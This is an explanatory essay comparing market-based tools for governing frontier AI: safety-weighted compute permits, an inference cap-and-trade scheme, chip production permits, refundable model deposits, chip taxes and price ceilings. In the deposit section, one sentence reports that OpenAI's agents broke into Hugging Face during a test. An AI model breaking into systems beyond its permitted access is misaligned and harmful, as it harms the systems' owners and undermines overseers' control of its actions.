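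In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Joel Christoph proposes that the number of permits a developer needs should depend on safety as well as compute. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same training run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and some of the auction revenue could pay for AI auditors in countries that lack them.

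At $3 million a permit, the multiplier could be a strong incentive to spend more on security. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 80 permits with a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 with a multiplier of 1.5, a difference of $210 million.

The multiplier would be hard to get right. Like officials who license training, evaluators would have no finished model to examine before training begins. A developer could instead hand in 150 permits at the start and get some back after testing. The evaluators would also face strong pressure from a client with $210 million at stake. The multiplier also changes how much training the cap allows. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, the same 1,000 permits would cover 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

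Christoph compares his multiplier to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. Before the 2008 financial crisis, though, many banks looked safe by risk-weighted measures while holding very little capital for their size. Regulators later added a minimum capital requirement that ignores risk weights. An AI permit system could similarly limit raw FLOP regardless of safety scores.

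Random audits suit carbon better than frontier AI. If permits for a run cost $300 million and a developer without them has a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine must be at least $1.5 billion to make cheating unprofitable. But Christoph doesn't aim to police every run as it happens, so an audit might uncover a dangerous run only after the model exists. He acknowledges that compute isn't the same as harm and that developers might split runs, and he presents permits as one layer among several. His proposal is a promising incentive for better safeguards, but it would need to be combined with licensing to stop a particular run.

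### Why *AI Cap-and-Trade* wouldn't slow training

Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* sounds similar, but its purpose is to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Bornstein and Bedi would cap inference and leave training alone, because they fear that a cap on all computation would harm research. Companies would get their allowances free, according to the formula

allowances = FLOP used × benchmark energy per FLOP × assistance factor.

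The assistance factor lets officials adjust a company's share. A company that used less energy per FLOP than the benchmark would have allowances left over to sell.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that, in their model, a company uses fewer FLOP with tradable allowances than without them. The company weighs better performance against the cost of computing, and trading raises the cost of each FLOP from a to a + b, where b is the price of an allowance. Its use therefore falls from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), where k describes how performance improves with compute. If k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, use falls by half.

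The proof treats each company's allowances as fixed, but under the formula they grow with the company's own use. If a company exactly matches the benchmark and has an assistance factor of 1, each extra FLOP earns the allowance needed to cover it, so b no longer affects the company's decision and it uses as much compute as before. Basing allowances on an average of past years, as the EU does for carbon, would only delay this effect. The system would therefore reward efficient chips and data centers but put no firm limit on inference, and it wouldn't restrain frontier training at all.

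### Permits to build chips

*Plan A*, a scenario from the team behind the forecast *AI 2027*, would apply permits earlier in the supply chain. Countries would cap how many chips and robots they produced each year, and companies would bid for permits to build them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, because the proceeds would go to citizens. It adds that the permit charge should be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, since companies pay before they build anything.

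Like a chip tax, chip permits require no record of which computation belonged to which model, and they also set a firm limit on quantity. The limit in *Plan A* is loose, however. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, production could still grow fourfold a year, and the American cap in 2032 would be 5 billion H100-equivalents. Chip sales have recently grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so the cap would restrain production only if AI-run factories greatly accelerated it. The reviewer expects the agreement's cap on robots to be the hardest part to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots over the United States, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had.

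### A deposit that developers get back

*AI Cap-and-Trade* also briefly suggests a deposit on AI models, based on bottle deposits. A developer would pay the government before building a model and get the money back with interest after a set period if the model had caused no safety problems.

Suppose the deposit for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is $500 million for three years. If the government pays 4% interest and the developer could have earned 12% elsewhere, the deposit costs the developer about $40 million a year, or $120 million in total. That is nearly as much as a 25% chip tax on the same run, even if the developer gets the whole deposit back. A start-up that had to pay investors 20% would lose about $240 million over the three years.

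The deposit also gives the developer a financial reason to be careful. If better safeguards cut the chance of forfeiting the $500 million from 10% to 5%, they save the developer an average of $25 million. The government already holds the money, so a developer can't avoid paying by going bankrupt, as it could with a fine. But $500 million is tiny compared with the harm from a disaster that kills millions, so a deposit would do more to prevent moderate accidents than catastrophes.

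A developer that stood to lose its $500 million deposit by reporting an accident would be tempted to hide it. The law could instead take $50 million for an accident the developer reported within 72 hours and the full deposit for one it concealed. The deposit would also have to cover the period before release, because a deposit that covered only released models wouldn't have been at risk when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

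The harder problem is deciding when to return the money. A shop can see that a customer has brought back a bottle, but three years without an incident don't prove that a model is safe, particularly if its weights are public and someone might misuse them in the fourth year. A deposit works best for models that stay in the developer's own data centers, because the developer can withdraw them before asking for a refund.

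### Whether the instruments help each other

A chip tax complements a licence because it produces information that licensing inspectors need. Tax returns with serial numbers and buyers' names could start a chip registry. Belfield sees such a registry as the first step, followed by records of each change of owner and random audits. Inspectors could then compare the chips a company had bought with the chips at its licensed sites. If a developer owned 200,000 accelerators but had declared only 150,000, inspectors would know to look for another cluster.

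American law generally keeps tax returns confidential, so Congress would have to let the tax office share these records with the licensing body. Congress would also be wise to give the registry its own legal basis, so that it didn't depend on the tax as the firearms registry did.

Equipment records can't replace checks on training. In *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, Montero (2004) studied a regulator who could see each company's pollution-control equipment but not its emissions or output. Direct standards sometimes led to lower emissions than tradable permits, and in some cases the best policy combined the two. An AI regulator who could count chips but not measure training runs would be in a similar position, and might do better to combine chip permits with required safeguards at every large site than to rely on permits alone.

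A chip tax and a permit system overlap more than they reinforce each other. In the first auction, a 25% chip tax would add $1.5 million to the cost of the chips for each permit's worth of compute. D would bid only $1.5 million for a permit instead of $3 million, and the permit price would fall to $1.5 million. Developers would do the same amount of training, and the government would collect the same $3 billion, half from the tax and half from the auction. The tax would still restrain experiments and inference, which the permits don't cover.

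A price ceiling can undermine a cap. In the second auction, developer A wanted 800 permits for a run of 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 16 times the size of Grok 4's. The permits would cost $9.6 billion at the ceiling price. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about 75 times that in 2026, so a company of their size could afford it. The government would also earn $4.8 billion from selling the 400 permits above its own cap, which would give it a reason to set the ceiling too low. A fixed reserve of extra permits, as Murray and colleagues proposed, would limit how far developers could exceed the cap but wouldn't stop A's run.

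A price ceiling is reasonable for harms that grow gradually with total computing, because slightly exceeding the cap does only slightly more damage. It makes little sense for a danger that appears suddenly in a single very large model, so the two need separate rules. For example, the law could cap total training at 10²⁸ FLOP with a price ceiling, and also forbid any single run above 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at any price until officials had tested smaller models and agreed to raise the limit. Developer A could then buy its 800 permits, but it would have to use them for at least four separate models, and inspectors would have to make sure that these weren't stages in training a single model.
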